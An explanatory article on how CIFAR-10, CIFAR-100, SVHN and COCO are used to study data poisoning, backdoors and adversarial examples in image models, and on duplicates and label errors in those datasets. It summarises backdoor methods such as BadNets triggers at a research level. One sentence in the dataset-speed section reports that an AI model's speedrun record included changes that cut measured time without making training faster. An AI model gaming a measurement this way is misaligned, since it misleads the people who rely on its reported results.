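# CIFAR, SVHN and Microsoft COCO as test datasets for research on poisoning and robustness

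## Poisoning, backdoors and adversarial examples, and how they are tested on image datasets

CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and Microsoft COCO are public collections of labelled photographs that researchers use to train and test image-recognition models. The CIFAR sets contain tiny pictures of animals, vehicles and other objects, SVHN contains cropped house numbers, and COCO contains everyday scenes with the objects outlined. Their makers wanted to measure how well a model could recognise things. Security researchers now also use them to study how an attacker can make a model go wrong by tampering with either its training images or the images it has to recognise afterwards.

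The simplest model in this research is the classifier, which takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Developers start with a neural network, which is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers. They run thousands of labelled images, called the training set, through the network and gradually adjust the numbers until its answers mostly match the labels. They hold back other labelled images, called the test set, to check the network on images it hasn't seen, because it can do very well on images it has in effect memorised and badly on new ones. CIFAR-10 comes already split into 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, in ten classes.

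### Attacks during training and attacks during use

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide to the field's vocabulary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides attacks by when they happen. Data poisoning happens during training, when an attacker can insert or change some of the training examples. Once the network is in use, an attacker can still alter its inputs. An adversarial example is an image changed so slightly that a person would still give it the same label, but the network gives it a different one.

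Some poisoning attacks aim to lower a network's overall accuracy until the service is useless, and an ordinary test will usually expose them. Others aim to get one particular image mislabelled, such as a single photograph of a car, while everything else works as before. A third kind plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input carries a chosen signal, called the trigger. The attacker creates the backdoor during training and later adds the trigger to any image the network should misread. Vassilev and colleagues point out that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control over both the training data and the later inputs. This makes them harder to carry out, but also hard to find, because ordinary test images don't contain the trigger.

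Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave the first example in *BadNets*. They imagined a customer who pays an outside firm to train a network and accepts it if it is accurate enough on private test images. A dishonest firm has to pass that check and still plant its backdoor. They first tried this on handwritten digits, using a few bright pixels in the corner of the image as the trigger and giving the marked training images false labels. The backdoored network misclassified 0.48% of ordinary digits, against 0.50% for one trained without the backdoor, and gave the attacker's answer on more than 99% of marked digits. They then used photographs of American road signs, with a trigger the size of a Post-it note. The network classified between 90% and 94% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs, depending on the picture on the note. Finally, they photographed a stop sign near their office with a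 yellow Post-it stuck to it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

Gu and colleagues assume an attacker who runs the whole training process, and in some of their digit experiments they adjusted the training settings to make the attack work. An attacker who can only slip a few images into someone else's dataset has far less power. A success rate therefore means little without a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker knows, controls and wants.

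### A standard experiment on CIFAR-10

Most later work gives the attacker the weaker position, with control over a small part of the data and nothing else. A typical experiment alters 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set. If $M$ is the number of altered images and $N$ the size of the training set, the poisoning rate is

$$\rho = \frac{M}{N} = \frac{500}{50{,}000} = 0.01.$$

An experimenter who wants a backdoor with "bird" as the target class might add the trigger to 500 training images. In a dirty-label attack, these images come from other classes and are falsely labeled "bird", so anyone who scrolls through the data may notice a truck with that label. In a clean-label attack, the altered images show birds and keep their correct label, so checking labels against pictures reveals no mismatch. The experimenter then trains a small network on all 50,000 images in the usual way and tests it twice.

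The first test uses the ordinary test images:

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{\text{unaltered test images that get their true label}}{\text{all unaltered test images}}$$

For a sense of scale, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, a software suite of 20 backdoor attacks and 32 defences, report 93.65% for a small network trained on untouched CIFAR-10. An attacker wants the poisoned network to land close to that. The second test adds the trigger to the test images:

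$$\text{attack success rate (ASR)} = \frac{\text{triggered test images that get the target label}}{\text{all triggered test images}}$$

The attack's success rate is best measured without the 1,000 test images that already show birds, because even an unpoisoned network would score nearly 10% just by recognising them.

When an attack aims to change the answer on a single image, each trained network gives one success or one failure, and the ASR is the share of networks on which the attack worked. Measuring it therefore takes a lot of compute. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) built a benchmark around the 500-image experiment and repeated each test 100 times, with a fresh random choice of images each time. They compute the standard error as $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is the observed success rate and $n$ the number of trials. At a success rate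 of 50%, 100 trials give a standard error of 5 percentage points. One of the earlier papers they re-examined had used 30 trials, which gives about 9 points at the same success rate.

### What the numbers leave out

Clean accuracy is an average, so a serious loss in one class may barely change it. In Gu and colleagues' road-sign experiment, the backdoored network whose trigger was a picture of a bomb scored 87.1% on clean images, compared with 90.0% for the clean network. On speed-limit signs, however, it scored only 76.3%, against the clean network's 88.3%. Small differences in accuracy can also be noise. Jordan (2024), in *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU*, reports a typical standard deviation of 0.14 percentage points between runs of the same training recipe, so a gap of 0.1 points between one poisoned network and one clean network is not evidence that poisoning affected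 accuracy.

The ASR has a less obvious problem, which is that a sticker can confuse a network that has no backdoor at all. Gu and colleagues checked this in a version of the attack where any wrong label counted as a success. The backdoored network got 98.7% of the marked signs wrong. But the honest network also did worse on marked signs, with accuracy down from 90.0% to 82.0%, so 18 of those 98.7 points would have been there without any poisoning. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* offers a partial repair: *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) counts only the inputs that the backdoored network got right before the trigger went on. In words,

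$$\text{stricter ASR} = \frac{\text{inputs right without the trigger, and given the target label with it}}{\text{inputs right without the trigger}}$$

This removes the network's ordinary mistakes, but not the mistakes that the trigger would have caused in a network without a backdoor. Accounting for those mistakes requires running such a network on the same marked images.

A low ASR after a defence can also be misleading, because the network may now give triggered images a label that is neither the attacker's target nor the correct one. Wu and colleagues therefore also report the share of triggered images that get their true label. This share and the ASR can add up to at most 100%. They call the share "robust accuracy", which is confusing because most of the literature uses that term for accuracy under adversarial examples.

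The poisoning rate alone does not determine how strong an attack is. Schwarzschild and colleagues held the rate at 1% while they changed the size of the training set, and the success of the attacks they tested varied with no consistent trend. A rate of 1% means 500 images on CIFAR-10 but about 90,000 on Open Images, a collection of about 9 million pictures from the web. A reader therefore needs both the number of poisoned images, $M$, and the size of the training set, $N$.

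### Measuring adversarial examples

Researchers usually limit attacks on a trained network with a perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make to an image. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers, each from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every number by up to 8, about 3% of the range. Poisoning researchers have adopted the same limit. Schwarzschild and colleagues applied it to all the attacks in their benchmark after finding that some supposedly clean-label methods with looser limits or none produced obviously distorted images.

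Write $f$ for the classifier, $x_i$ for a test image, $y_i$ for its true label and $\varepsilon$ for the budget. Over $n$ test images,

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\,i : f(x') = y_i \text{ for every } x' \text{ within } \varepsilon \text{ of } x_i\,\}.$$

Robust accuracy is hard to measure because nobody can try every altered image within the perturbation budget. Experimenters instead run an attack that searches for one that the network misclassifies, and count the test images on which the search fails. A weak search misses some of these altered images, which makes the score too high. Unless there is a mathematical proof for the network in question, a published robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit that a stronger attack can later lower.

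The strength of the search depends a good deal on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the network's internals and can calculate which small changes will do the most damage. A black-box attacker can at most submit images and see the network's answers. The black-box case is closer to what an outsider faces, and researchers study the white-box case mainly because it is the worst case. The designer of an adaptive attack also knows which defence is in place and builds the attack to get around it. Vassilev and colleagues report that one team beat 13 published defences this way, and advise against trusting a defence that has been tested only against standard attacks.

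Robust accuracy also doesn't measure how well a model handles changes outside the 8/255 budget. A real attacker could make such changes, for example by adding a sticker, cropping the image or blurring it heavily.

### When the model has to find the objects as well

Research on COCO mostly concerns object detectors, which return a list of boxes instead of the single label a classifier gives the whole image. Each box has a position, a name and a confidence score, and the list may be empty or contain dozens of boxes. The road-sign network of Gu and colleagues was a detector in which one part proposed regions that might contain a sign and another part identified what was in them.

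An attacker thus has more ways to succeed, since an object can vanish from the list, appear under the wrong name, or turn up where there is nothing. But the attack tends to be harder because, as Vassilev and colleagues explain, a detector considers many overlapping boxes at different scales and the attacker has to defeat all the ones that matter. Plain accuracy does not suit this kind of output, so researchers use mean average precision (mAP), which rises when the boxes are in the right place and carry the right names, averaged over the classes. A fall in mAP does not show which of these three failures occurred.

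### Why researchers use small public datasets

The main reason is that training on CIFAR-10 takes little time and money. In October 2017, according to the leaderboard of Stanford DAWN, a university project that ran a training-speed contest, a network needed more than ten hours and $9.48 of rented computing on a single graphics processor (GPU) to reach 94% accuracy on the dataset. By 2024, Jordan had a recipe that took 3.29 seconds on one Nvidia A100. Fulcrum's *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports 1.828 seconds on the same type of chip, using a recipe that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 improved from an earlier record of 1.98 seconds. Fulcrum got this figure after removing changes that lowered the measured time without making training faster.

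Poisoning papers rarely use these record recipes, but an ordinary training run of ResNet-18, a common small network, still takes only about five minutes by Jordan's estimate. A hundred runs therefore take a little over eight hours on one chip. Since every poisoning trial requires training a network again, training time limits what a university group can measure.

The fixed split also helps researchers compare new results with older ones, because everyone trains on the same 50,000 images and tests on the same 10,000. These comparisons are still often less exact than they seem. Schwarzschild and colleagues looked at four well-known attacks, all tested on CIFAR-10, and found that the headline figures came from different networks, training methods and perturbation budgets.

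These experiments also hurt nobody, because a backdoored CIFAR-10 classifier doesn't control a car. When Gu and colleagues tested a real stop sign, they made sure there were no cars in the area and afterwards removed the Post-it they had stuck on it.

These datasets are convenient, but they differ from the systems that people worry about. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) warn in *SoK*, a review of research on backdoor defences, that testing a defence only on toy datasets can give a false sense of security. Attacks can also look more effective than they are. Schwarzschild and colleagues reproduced one single-image attack on CIFAR-10 in roughly its original setting, where the poisoner tampers with the last stage of training, and it worked 92% of the time. In their standard experiment, also on CIFAR-10 but with 500 altered images, the 8/255 limit and training from scratch, the same method worked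 1.33% of the time.

Real attackers may not calculate their changes to an image within a pixel budget. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which researchers went through 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial ones. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead. Laboratory conditions can also make an attack easier than it would be in practice. Unlike street scenes, the ordinary images in Gu and colleagues' digit experiment were all dark in the corner that held the trigger, so nothing could set off the backdoor by accident.

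A success rate on CIFAR-10 would carry over to a working system only if an attacker could get a comparable number of images into its training data. The altered images would also have to survive any filtering and retraining by the operator, and the trigger or perturbation would have to still work when captured by a camera. How often do these conditions hold, and what can be inferred from a laboratory success rate about the risk to a deployed system when they don't?

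## What CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and COCO contain, and the errors found in them

The images and labels in CIFAR-10 and COCO affect how informative a success rate on either dataset is. The table describes the four datasets and four others that appear as comparisons in later results.

| Dataset | Year | Source of the images | Task | Image size in pixels | Classes | Training images | Test images | Label |
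|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2009 | Web image searches | Name the object | 32 × 32 | 10 | 50,000 | 10,000 | One class per image |
| CIFAR-100 | 2009 | Web image searches | Name the object | 32 × 32 | 100, in 20 groups | 50,000 | 10,000 | One class and one group per image |
| SVHN | 2011 | Google Street View | Read the digit | 32 × 32 | 10 | 73,257, plus 531,131 easier extras | 26,032 | One digit per image |
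| COCO (2017 split) | 2014 | Flickr | Find, name and outline the objects | Varied | 80 | 118,287 | 5,000 (validation) | Name, box and outline per object; five captions per image |
| MNIST | 1998 | Scanned handwriting | Read the digit | 28 × 28, grey | 10 | 60,000 | 10,000 | One digit per image |
| GTSRB | 2011 | Video of German roads | Name the traffic sign | 15 × 15 to 250 × 250 | 43 | 39,209 | 12,630 | One class per image |
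| Tiny ImageNet | 2015 | Part of ImageNet | Name the object | 64 × 64 | 200 | 100,000 | 10,000 (validation) | One class per image |
| ImageNet (contest version) | 2012 | Web image searches | Name the object | Varied | 1,000 | 1.28 million | 50,000 (validation) | One class per image |

GTSRB stands for German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark. Where the table lists "validation", the organisers have not published the labels of the real test set, so researchers usually test on a separate set of images with public labels.

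### Where the CIFAR images come from

The CIFAR datasets are two small, hand-checked samples of a much larger collection called 80 Million Tiny Images. Researchers at MIT and New York University built that collection by entering about 75,000 English nouns into web search engines and shrinking the resulting images to 32 by 32 pixels. They kept the search word as a rough label, which was often wrong. *Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images* (Krizhevsky, 2009) describes how a team at the University of Toronto paid students to pick out a usable part of the collection. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research funded the work, and the datasets are named after it.

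Each student received one class, such as "ship", and looked through all the search results for that word and for narrower ones such as "frigate" or "ocean liner", removing pictures that didn't fit. They kept an image if they would probably have named the class when asked for one basic word for the main object. They rejected cartoons, line drawings and pictures with two equally prominent objects, even if both belonged to the class. They could keep pictures with odd viewpoints, cluttered backgrounds or partly hidden objects. When unsure, they were to reject the image, because including a wrong image was worse than leaving out a good one. The students were paid by the hour, so they had no reason to rush, and the researchers then checked every label themselves.

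CIFAR-10 is much cleaner than raw web data. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) note in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* that many pictures in Tiny Images, the source of CIFAR-10, don't match their search word at all. A truck labelled "bird" would hardly stand out there, but it would in CIFAR-10. Suspicious labels are therefore easier for defences to find in CIFAR-10 than in freshly scraped web data.

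Recht and colleagues traced the CIFAR-10 images back to the search words used to collect them. In the airplane class, the most common search word is "stealth bomber" and the third most common is "stealth fighter".

CIFAR-100 has 600 images per class, compared with 6,000 in CIFAR-10. Its classes are in groups of five, such as "reptiles", which contains crocodile, dinosaur, lizard, snake and turtle. The idea was that classes in the same group would be harder for a network to tell apart. Some of the groups are loose. The fruit and vegetables group includes mushrooms, which Krizhevsky acknowledges aren't really either in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, the download page for both collections. No class appears in both datasets. For example, pickup trucks are a class in CIFAR-100, and the labellers kept them out of both "automobile" and "truck" in CIFAR-10.

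Class size matters for poisoning. Altering 500 training images changes 1% of either CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, but 500 images are a tenth of a class in CIFAR-10 and a whole class in CIFAR-100. A clean-label attack on CIFAR-100 that takes all its images from the target class therefore can't alter more than 1% of the training set.

In 2020 Abeba Birhane and Vinay Prabhu reported that the labels in Tiny Images included racist and misogynistic slurs and that some of the pictures were offensive. Its creators took the dataset offline and asked researchers to stop using it and delete their copies. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 stayed in use. Their download page includes a citation request and a checksum for each file, so users can confirm that they have the same data as everyone else. But researchers can no longer take more pictures from Tiny Images without going against its creators' request. This rules out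 repeating two of the most useful checks on CIFAR, which both used new test images from Tiny Images.

### Duplicate images and wrong labels in CIFAR

A network can classify a test image correctly from memory if the image is also in the training set. To find such images, Barz and Denzler, in *Do we train on test data?*, trained a small network and used its internal representations to match every test image with the closest training image. They then checked the pairs by eye, starting with the closest. They counted as duplicates exact copies, different edits of the same photograph, and pictures so alike that a viewer would need a second glance to tell them apart.

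"Do We Train on Test Data? Purging CIFAR of Near-Duplicates" reports that 3.3% of CIFAR-10 test images and 10% of CIFAR-100 test images are duplicates. In CIFAR-10, 286 test images had a duplicate in the training set and another 39 had one within the test set. For CIFAR-100, the numbers were 891 and 104. An ordinary network, ResNet-110, made no errors on the CIFAR-10 test images with a duplicate in the training set, but got 5.3% of the whole test set wrong. On CIFAR-100, its error rate was 2.9% on the test images with a training duplicate and 26% overall.

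Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicates with new pictures from Tiny Images and called the result ciFAIR. Error rates rose by an average of 0.41 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 on CIFAR-100. The ranking of the six networks they tested stayed the same, except that two networks that had been 0.01 points apart on CIFAR-10 swapped places.

Duplicates make little difference when comparing a poisoned network with a clean one, since both can memorize the same images. They matter more for attacks on a single image. If the training set contains a correctly labeled near-duplicate of the target, the attack has to overcome what the network learns from it, which probably makes the attack harder. Out of 100 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 targets, about three would have a near-duplicate, too few to noticeably change the success rate. On CIFAR-100 about nine would, and if the attack failed on all of them,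 the success rate would be up to nine percentage points lower than on a set without duplicates, which is more than the standard error of a 100-trial test.

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 also contain wrong labels. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used trained networks to find test images with improbable labels and showed each image to five paid online workers. They counted a label as an error when fewer than three of the five agreed with it. In CIFAR-10, the workers confirmed 54 errors (0.54% of the test set) among 275 suspect images. In CIFAR-100, they confirmed 585 errors (5.85%), about the same rate as in ImageNet (5.83%) and far above that in MNIST (0.15%). The study did not cover SVHN or COCO.

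These are minimum figures, because nobody checked the images that the networks did not flag. But some of the confirmed cases are not clear errors. Of the 54 CIFAR-10 images, 32 had no majority answer among the workers, and most workers agreed on the suggested replacement for only 18. Some images are hard to make out at 32 by 32 pixels.

CIFAR-100 has ten times as many errors as CIFAR-10, even though Krizhevsky describes both as made by the same method. Barz and Denzler noticed that CIFAR-100 contains cartoons and pictures with several objects, which the CIFAR-10 rules exclude, and suspect that the team relaxed the rules. Krizhevsky mentions one exception, which let labellers accept several objects when the class name was plural. Barz and Denzler also found exact copies in CIFAR-100 but none in CIFAR-10, which suggests that the makers did not remove duplicates from CIFAR-100. Its finer classes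 probably contribute too, since a maple is harder to tell from an oak than a frog is from a ship.

When two networks are tested on the same images, a wrong label usually affects both scores equally and leaves the difference between them unchanged. The known errors could create a false gap of at most 0.54 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.85 points on CIFAR-100, if one network agreed with every wrong label and the other with none. Northcutt and colleagues found that larger networks reproduced the wrong labels more often than smaller ones, which inflated their scores on the standard test. Correcting the labels did not change the ranking of networks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, but on CIFAR-10 the small network VGG-11 would overtake the larger VGG-19 if the share of mislabelled test images rose by 5%. A gap of one or two points on CIFAR-100 between networks of different sizes is therefore weak evidence that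 one is better.

Natural label errors also hinder defences that search the training data for false labels. Northcutt and colleagues audited only the test sets, but if the training sets have the same error rates, CIFAR-10 has about 270 mislabelled training images and CIFAR-100 about 2,900. An attacker who mislabels 500 more images would nearly triple the number of wrong labels in CIFAR-10 but raise it by only about a sixth in CIFAR-100. A defence that removes dirty-label poison from CIFAR-10 may therefore do noticeably worse on CIFAR-100 against the same attack.

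### A fresh test set for CIFAR-10

Researchers have tuned networks against the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images for years, so the networks may suit those images in particular. To check, Recht and colleagues built a new test set of about 2,000 images, called CIFAR-10.1, following the original procedure as closely as they could. They used the 25 most common search words for each class to find pictures in Tiny Images that CIFAR-10 had not used. One of them took the role of the student labeller and followed the original instructions, and another took the role of the supervising researcher and removed unclear cases. They matched the original mix of search words, removed near-duplicates and ran no network on the pictures until the set was finished.

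All of the 30 or so models they tested did worse on it. Common networks of the VGG and ResNet families fell from about 93% to about 85%, and the best one from 97.1% to 93.0%. The ranking, however, changed very little. In percentages, a straight line describes the relation well:

$$\text{accuracy on CIFAR-10.1} \approx 1.62 \times \text{accuracy on CIFAR-10} - 65.5$$

A network that scores 93% on the old test should score about 85% on the new one, and each additional point on the old test corresponds to about 1.6 more points on the new one. One training technique added only 0.12 points to a strong network's score on the old test but about 1.5 points on the new one.

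This pattern is hard to reconcile with the suspicion that motivated the study, that researchers had tuned their networks too closely to the old test. If they had, the most recent and highest-scoring networks should have lost the most accuracy, but they lost the least. The same team argued in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) that this over-tuning was likelier on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet because tuning takes much less computation there, which makes its absence more convincing. Adjusting the training settings recovered only about 0.6 points of the loss. Recht and colleagues conclude that the networks are sensitive to very small changes in the kind of images they receive, even when nobody is trying to fool them, though the team could not identify exactly what had changed between the two sets.

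*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) used the new images to check that its results did not come from quirks of the old test set. Two networks, each trained on a different deliberately altered version of CIFAR-10, scored 44% and 55% on CIFAR-10.1, where guessing gives 10%. Both did better than the straight line predicts.

This drop makes it harder to detect poisoning from a network's accuracy. The backdoor in Gu and colleagues' digit experiment changed the error rate by only 0.02 percentage points, whereas new test pictures meant to be equivalent to the old ones raised the error rate of ordinary networks by about eight points. A customer who buys a network and finds it several points worse on their own photographs than on the CIFAR-10 test therefore has no reason to suspect tampering, because such a drop is common.

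CIFAR-10.1 can't reliably measure small differences in accuracy either, because it has only 2,000 images. At that size, a measured accuracy of 90% is uncertain by more than a percentage point in each direction. The dataset can show whether a large effect persists on new images, but it can't distinguish a poisoned network that loses half a point from a clean one. Other variants, such as CIFAR-10-C, which contains artificially blurred and noisy images, are larger but test a different kind of change.

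### House numbers in SVHN

SVHN (Street View House Numbers) came out of Google's effort to read house numbers in its street photographs so that it could place addresses more precisely on its maps. *Reading Digits in Natural Images with Unsupervised Feature Learning* (Netzer, Wang and colleagues, 2011) presented more than 600,000 labelled digits from these photographs as a test for other researchers.

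Netzer and colleagues built SVHN from street scenes in cities in several countries, using software to detect house-number signs. They set the software to accept almost anything, because a stricter setting would have favoured signs that were easy to detect. As a result, 99% of the detections were not house numbers. Online workers removed the false detections, typed in the numbers and drew a box around each digit. Netzer and colleagues released the data both as whole signs at their original size and as single digits resized to 32 by 32 pixels. Poisoning and robustness papers nearly always use the single digits.

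The extra set of 531,131 digits comes from a stricter setting of the same software. That setting missed about half of the signs that the loose setting had caught, so the extra digits are on average easier to read. A poisoning rate of one percent means 733 images without the extra set and 6,044 with it. Adding the extra set also makes most of the clean training images the easy kind.

Resizing also introduced distractors into SVHN. A digit is taller than it is wide, so a square crop includes whatever is beside it, which on a house-number sign is often another digit. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Street View House Numbers* warns of these distractors and gives the licence as non-commercial use only. In a crop of the "6" from a house number 69, part of the "9" is usually visible, but only "6" counts as correct. A network that outputs "9" has recognised a digit that is in the picture. An attacker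 who wants that output may need only to make the "9" slightly more prominent, which is easier than creating one from nothing. Some of the measured weakness of SVHN networks may come from this, though the label alone doesn't show which images have a readable neighbour.

The digits are also small and sometimes barely legible. Their median height in the original photographs is 28 pixels, and the smallest are 9 pixels high. A few of the SVHN researchers tried the task without seeing the rest of the sign and estimated human accuracy at 98.0%. On images their best model misclassified, they read 82% of the digits up to 25 pixels high and all of those above 75 pixels. An error rate of around 2% on SVHN is therefore about the same as a person's, and a change of a few tenths of a percentage point near that level may involve digits that nobody can read with confidence.

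SVHN's classes, unlike CIFAR-10's, are uneven in size because house numbers start at 1 and most streets are short. The training set has 13,861 ones (19%) but only 4,659 nines (6%). Almost 20% of the test images show a 1, so if "1" is the attacker's target, including those images when measuring the attack success rate inflates it about twice as much as the same mistake does on CIFAR-10. In a clean-label attack, altering 733 images, or 1% of the training set, changes about 5% of the class if the target is 1 but about 16% if it is 9. The same 1% poisoning rate is therefore not equivalent across papers that use different target digits.

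*Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Goodfellow, Bulatov and colleagues, 2013) presented a network that read whole house numbers at once. On SVHN, it got 97.84% of single digits and 96.03% of complete numbers right. The paper also tested the security of Google's reCAPTCHA service, which used to protect websites by asking visitors to type out distorted text, on the assumption that people could read it and software could not. A very similar network, trained on reCAPTCHA puzzles, solved the hardest category with 99.8% accuracy.

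That attack differs from the others in this field because it changes neither the training data nor the image. It works because the software became good enough at reading. It also shows that skill on SVHN carried over to a harder and more practical problem. Goodfellow and colleagues also had access to tens of millions of Google's own street numbers from more than a dozen countries. Their accuracy on complete numbers there was 91%, about five points lower than on the public dataset.

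### Everyday scenes in COCO

For *Microsoft COCO*, Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014) wanted pictures unlike those in CIFAR, with objects that are often small, half hidden or surrounded by clutter. They thought that computers failed on such pictures but already handled simpler ones fairly well, such as the tidy photographs of a single bicycle, centred and seen from the side, that a web search for "bike" mostly brings up. They searched Flickr, a site for amateur photographs, for pairs of things such as "dog + car", which tends to bring up ordinary scenes with many other objects. The resulting 328,000 images contain an average of 7.7 labelled objects each, and only 10% show objects of a single category.

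The COCO team compiled 272 candidate categories from existing lists and from the things that children aged four to eight could name around them, then chose 91 by vote. The published data has outlines for 80 of these. The team dropped the other 11, including "street sign", which was too ambiguous to label, and "shoe", which was too common. "Stop sign" is one of the 80, which is partly why COCO appears so often in work on attacks against self-driving cars.

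Paid online workers labelled the images in stages. Eight workers first marked which categories each image contained. Lin and colleagues accepted a category if even one of the eight had marked it, because later workers could remove false ones. Another eight then put a cross on each object of a given category. Finally, one worker drew an outline around each object, and three to five others judged whether it was good enough. Workers could draw outlines only after passing a training task, which about two thirds of candidates failed. The labelling took more than 70,000 hours of work. The team also collected five written captions for each image.

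When an image contained many objects of one kind, such as a crowd of spectators or a truckload of bananas, workers outlined 10 to 15 of them and marked the rest as a single "crowd" area. The scoring rules ignore what a detector finds in these areas, so an attack that hides people there does not change the score.

Reported sizes of COCO vary because the dataset grew. The 2014 release had 82,783 training and 40,504 validation images. The 2017 version, which most papers now use, has the same 123,287 images but keeps only 5,000 for validation. *Semantic Segmentation based Scene Understanding in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) lists 330,000 images, more than 200,000 of them labelled, with 1.5 million objects, and mentions later additions such as body-joint positions for 250,000 people. COCO's makers allow free use of the labels with credit, but the photographs belong to the photographers and are subject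 to Flickr's terms.

### Four re-annotations of COCO

Four teams have since gone over COCO's labels again. They looked for different things, and their results make sense only with that in mind.

Zimmermann, Szeto and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking a Benchmark*, had annotators at the labelling company Sama revise the labels on all 123,287 COCO images. The annotators drew much tighter outlines, split crowds into individual objects and ignored anything smaller than 10 by 10 pixels. Their version, Sama-COCO, has more objects than the original in 47 of the 80 categories. The team doesn't claim that it is better, only that it follows different rules. Detectors scored higher on validation labels that followed the same rules as their training labels. One trained on the original labels scored 40.3 mAP on the original validation labels and 39.1 on Sama's, while one trained on Sama's labels scored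 40.9 on Sama's and 38.4 on the original.

Zimmermann and colleagues then scored Sama's boxes against the original COCO labels, as if a detector had produced them, and got 48.3 mAP. Some of the best detectors score higher. The researchers take this as a sign that detectors learn the labelling habits of COCO's annotators as well as the look of the objects.

Singh, Yadav and colleagues (2024) also focused mainly on outlines in *Benchmarking Object Detectors with COCO*. The original drawing tool allowed only straight edges and no holes, so the handle of a cup appears solid. Outlines of dining tables only sometimes include the plates. The team redrew the outlines with Segment Anything, a model that traces objects precisely, then checked every outline in the validation set by eye and corrected about 900 by hand. They also added missing objects, mostly from LVIS, a more thorough set of labels for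 the same photographs. The resulting dataset, COCO-ReM, has 40,689 labelled objects in the validation set, up from 36,781, and 1,093,027 in the training set, up from 860,001.

All fifty detectors that Singh and colleagues tested scored higher on the new labels, the best one by 7.7 points. Sharpening the outlines alone raised the average score of four strong detectors from 49.6 to 57.3, because good outlines had been counted as bad under the old labels. Adding the missing objects then lowered the average to 55.5.

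In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) focused on objects that the original workers had missed. Several rounds of annotators marked everything they could see in the 5,000 validation images, others drew boxes, and at least 11 people then judged what each box contained. The number of labelled objects rose by 40%, from 36,781 to 51,487.

Only some of these additions correct mistakes in COCO. Penquitt and colleagues labelled every object separately, including tiny ones and many that the original workers had deliberately left in crowd areas. They counted 16,219 missing objects under a loose rule, but only 2,685 (7% of the original total) when they required a height of at least 40 pixels and agreement of at least 80%. In a separate check of 600 images, experts found that the original labels missed 13% of the visible objects and the new labels missed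 6%. Wrong names were rarer, affecting under 1% of objects in the comparison of old and new labels.

*RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) reports label errors in POPE, a popular test of whether models that handle both images and text report objects that aren't in the image. POPE pairs 500 COCO images with questions such as "Is there a motorcycle in the image?" Half the answers are "yes" and half are "no" according to COCO's labels. Two people rechecked all the answers and found that 9.3% of the "yes" answers were wrong and another 13.8% were debatable, such as a teddy bear labeled as a bear. Only 1.7% of the "no" answers were wrong.

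This is compatible with the finding that missing objects are the main flaw, because an unlabelled object changes the answer to a yes-or-no question only if it is the sole one of its kind in the picture. If the tenth person in a street scene is unlabelled, the labels still show that there is a person. The direction of the errors also fits the way Lin and colleagues collected the labels. One vote out of eight was enough to put a category on the list, and the later workers who were supposed to remove false categories evidently missed some.

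### Why some rankings changed and others didn't

Penquitt and colleagues report that the ranking of detectors stayed largely stable under their new labels, while Neuhaus and Hein found that theirs changed a great deal. Part of the explanation is that the six detectors in the first study were far apart to begin with, ranging from 28.7 to 56.9 mAP on the original labels. Most lost four or five points on the new labels, which is too little to change the order of models with such different scores. Some models with closer scores did change places. RT-DETR went from 0.7 points ahead of YOLOv8-L to 0.6 behind, and YOLO-World overtook Faster R-CNN after trailing it by 2.6 points. The ranking can fairly be called largely stable, but that result depends as much on which six models were compared as on COCO.

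The 17 models in RePOPE were much closer together, with F1 scores between 85.7% and 90.1%. F1 combines the share of real objects a model finds with the share of its "yes" answers that are right. Almost one "yes" label in ten was wrong, so correcting the labels could easily change the models' ranking.

Most of the errors were false "yes" labels, so they also favoured models that answer "yes" readily. InternVL2.5-26B, which answered "yes" to 54% of the questions, fell from first place to tenth after the correction. The larger InternVL2.5-78B, which answered "yes" to 44%, rose from twelfth to second. After Neuhaus and Hein had corrected the labels and removed the debatable cases, "yes" was the right answer to about 43% of the remaining questions, which is closer to the larger model's rate.

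The COCO-ReM results fit the same explanation. Many pairs among its fifty detectors swapped places in the ranking under the new labels. In most of those pairs, the detector that moved ahead belonged to a family of models that draws sharper outlines, which the coarse old labels had put at a disadvantage. Label errors change the ranking when they favor one kind of output, especially among models with similar scores, but not when they raise or lower every model's score equally.

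The same reasoning applies when comparing a detector's scores with and without an attack. Label errors that affect both scores equally have little effect on the comparison. But an attack that makes objects vanish also makes the detector less likely to report objects that COCO failed to label, so the errors no longer affect both scores equally. Suppose a detector finds a distant pedestrian whom COCO's workers overlooked. That detection counts as a false alarm. If the attack then hides the pedestrian, the false alarm disappears and the score improves slightly, which offsets part of the real damage. The fall in mAP therefore understates the damage, most of all for small objects, which have the most missing labels.

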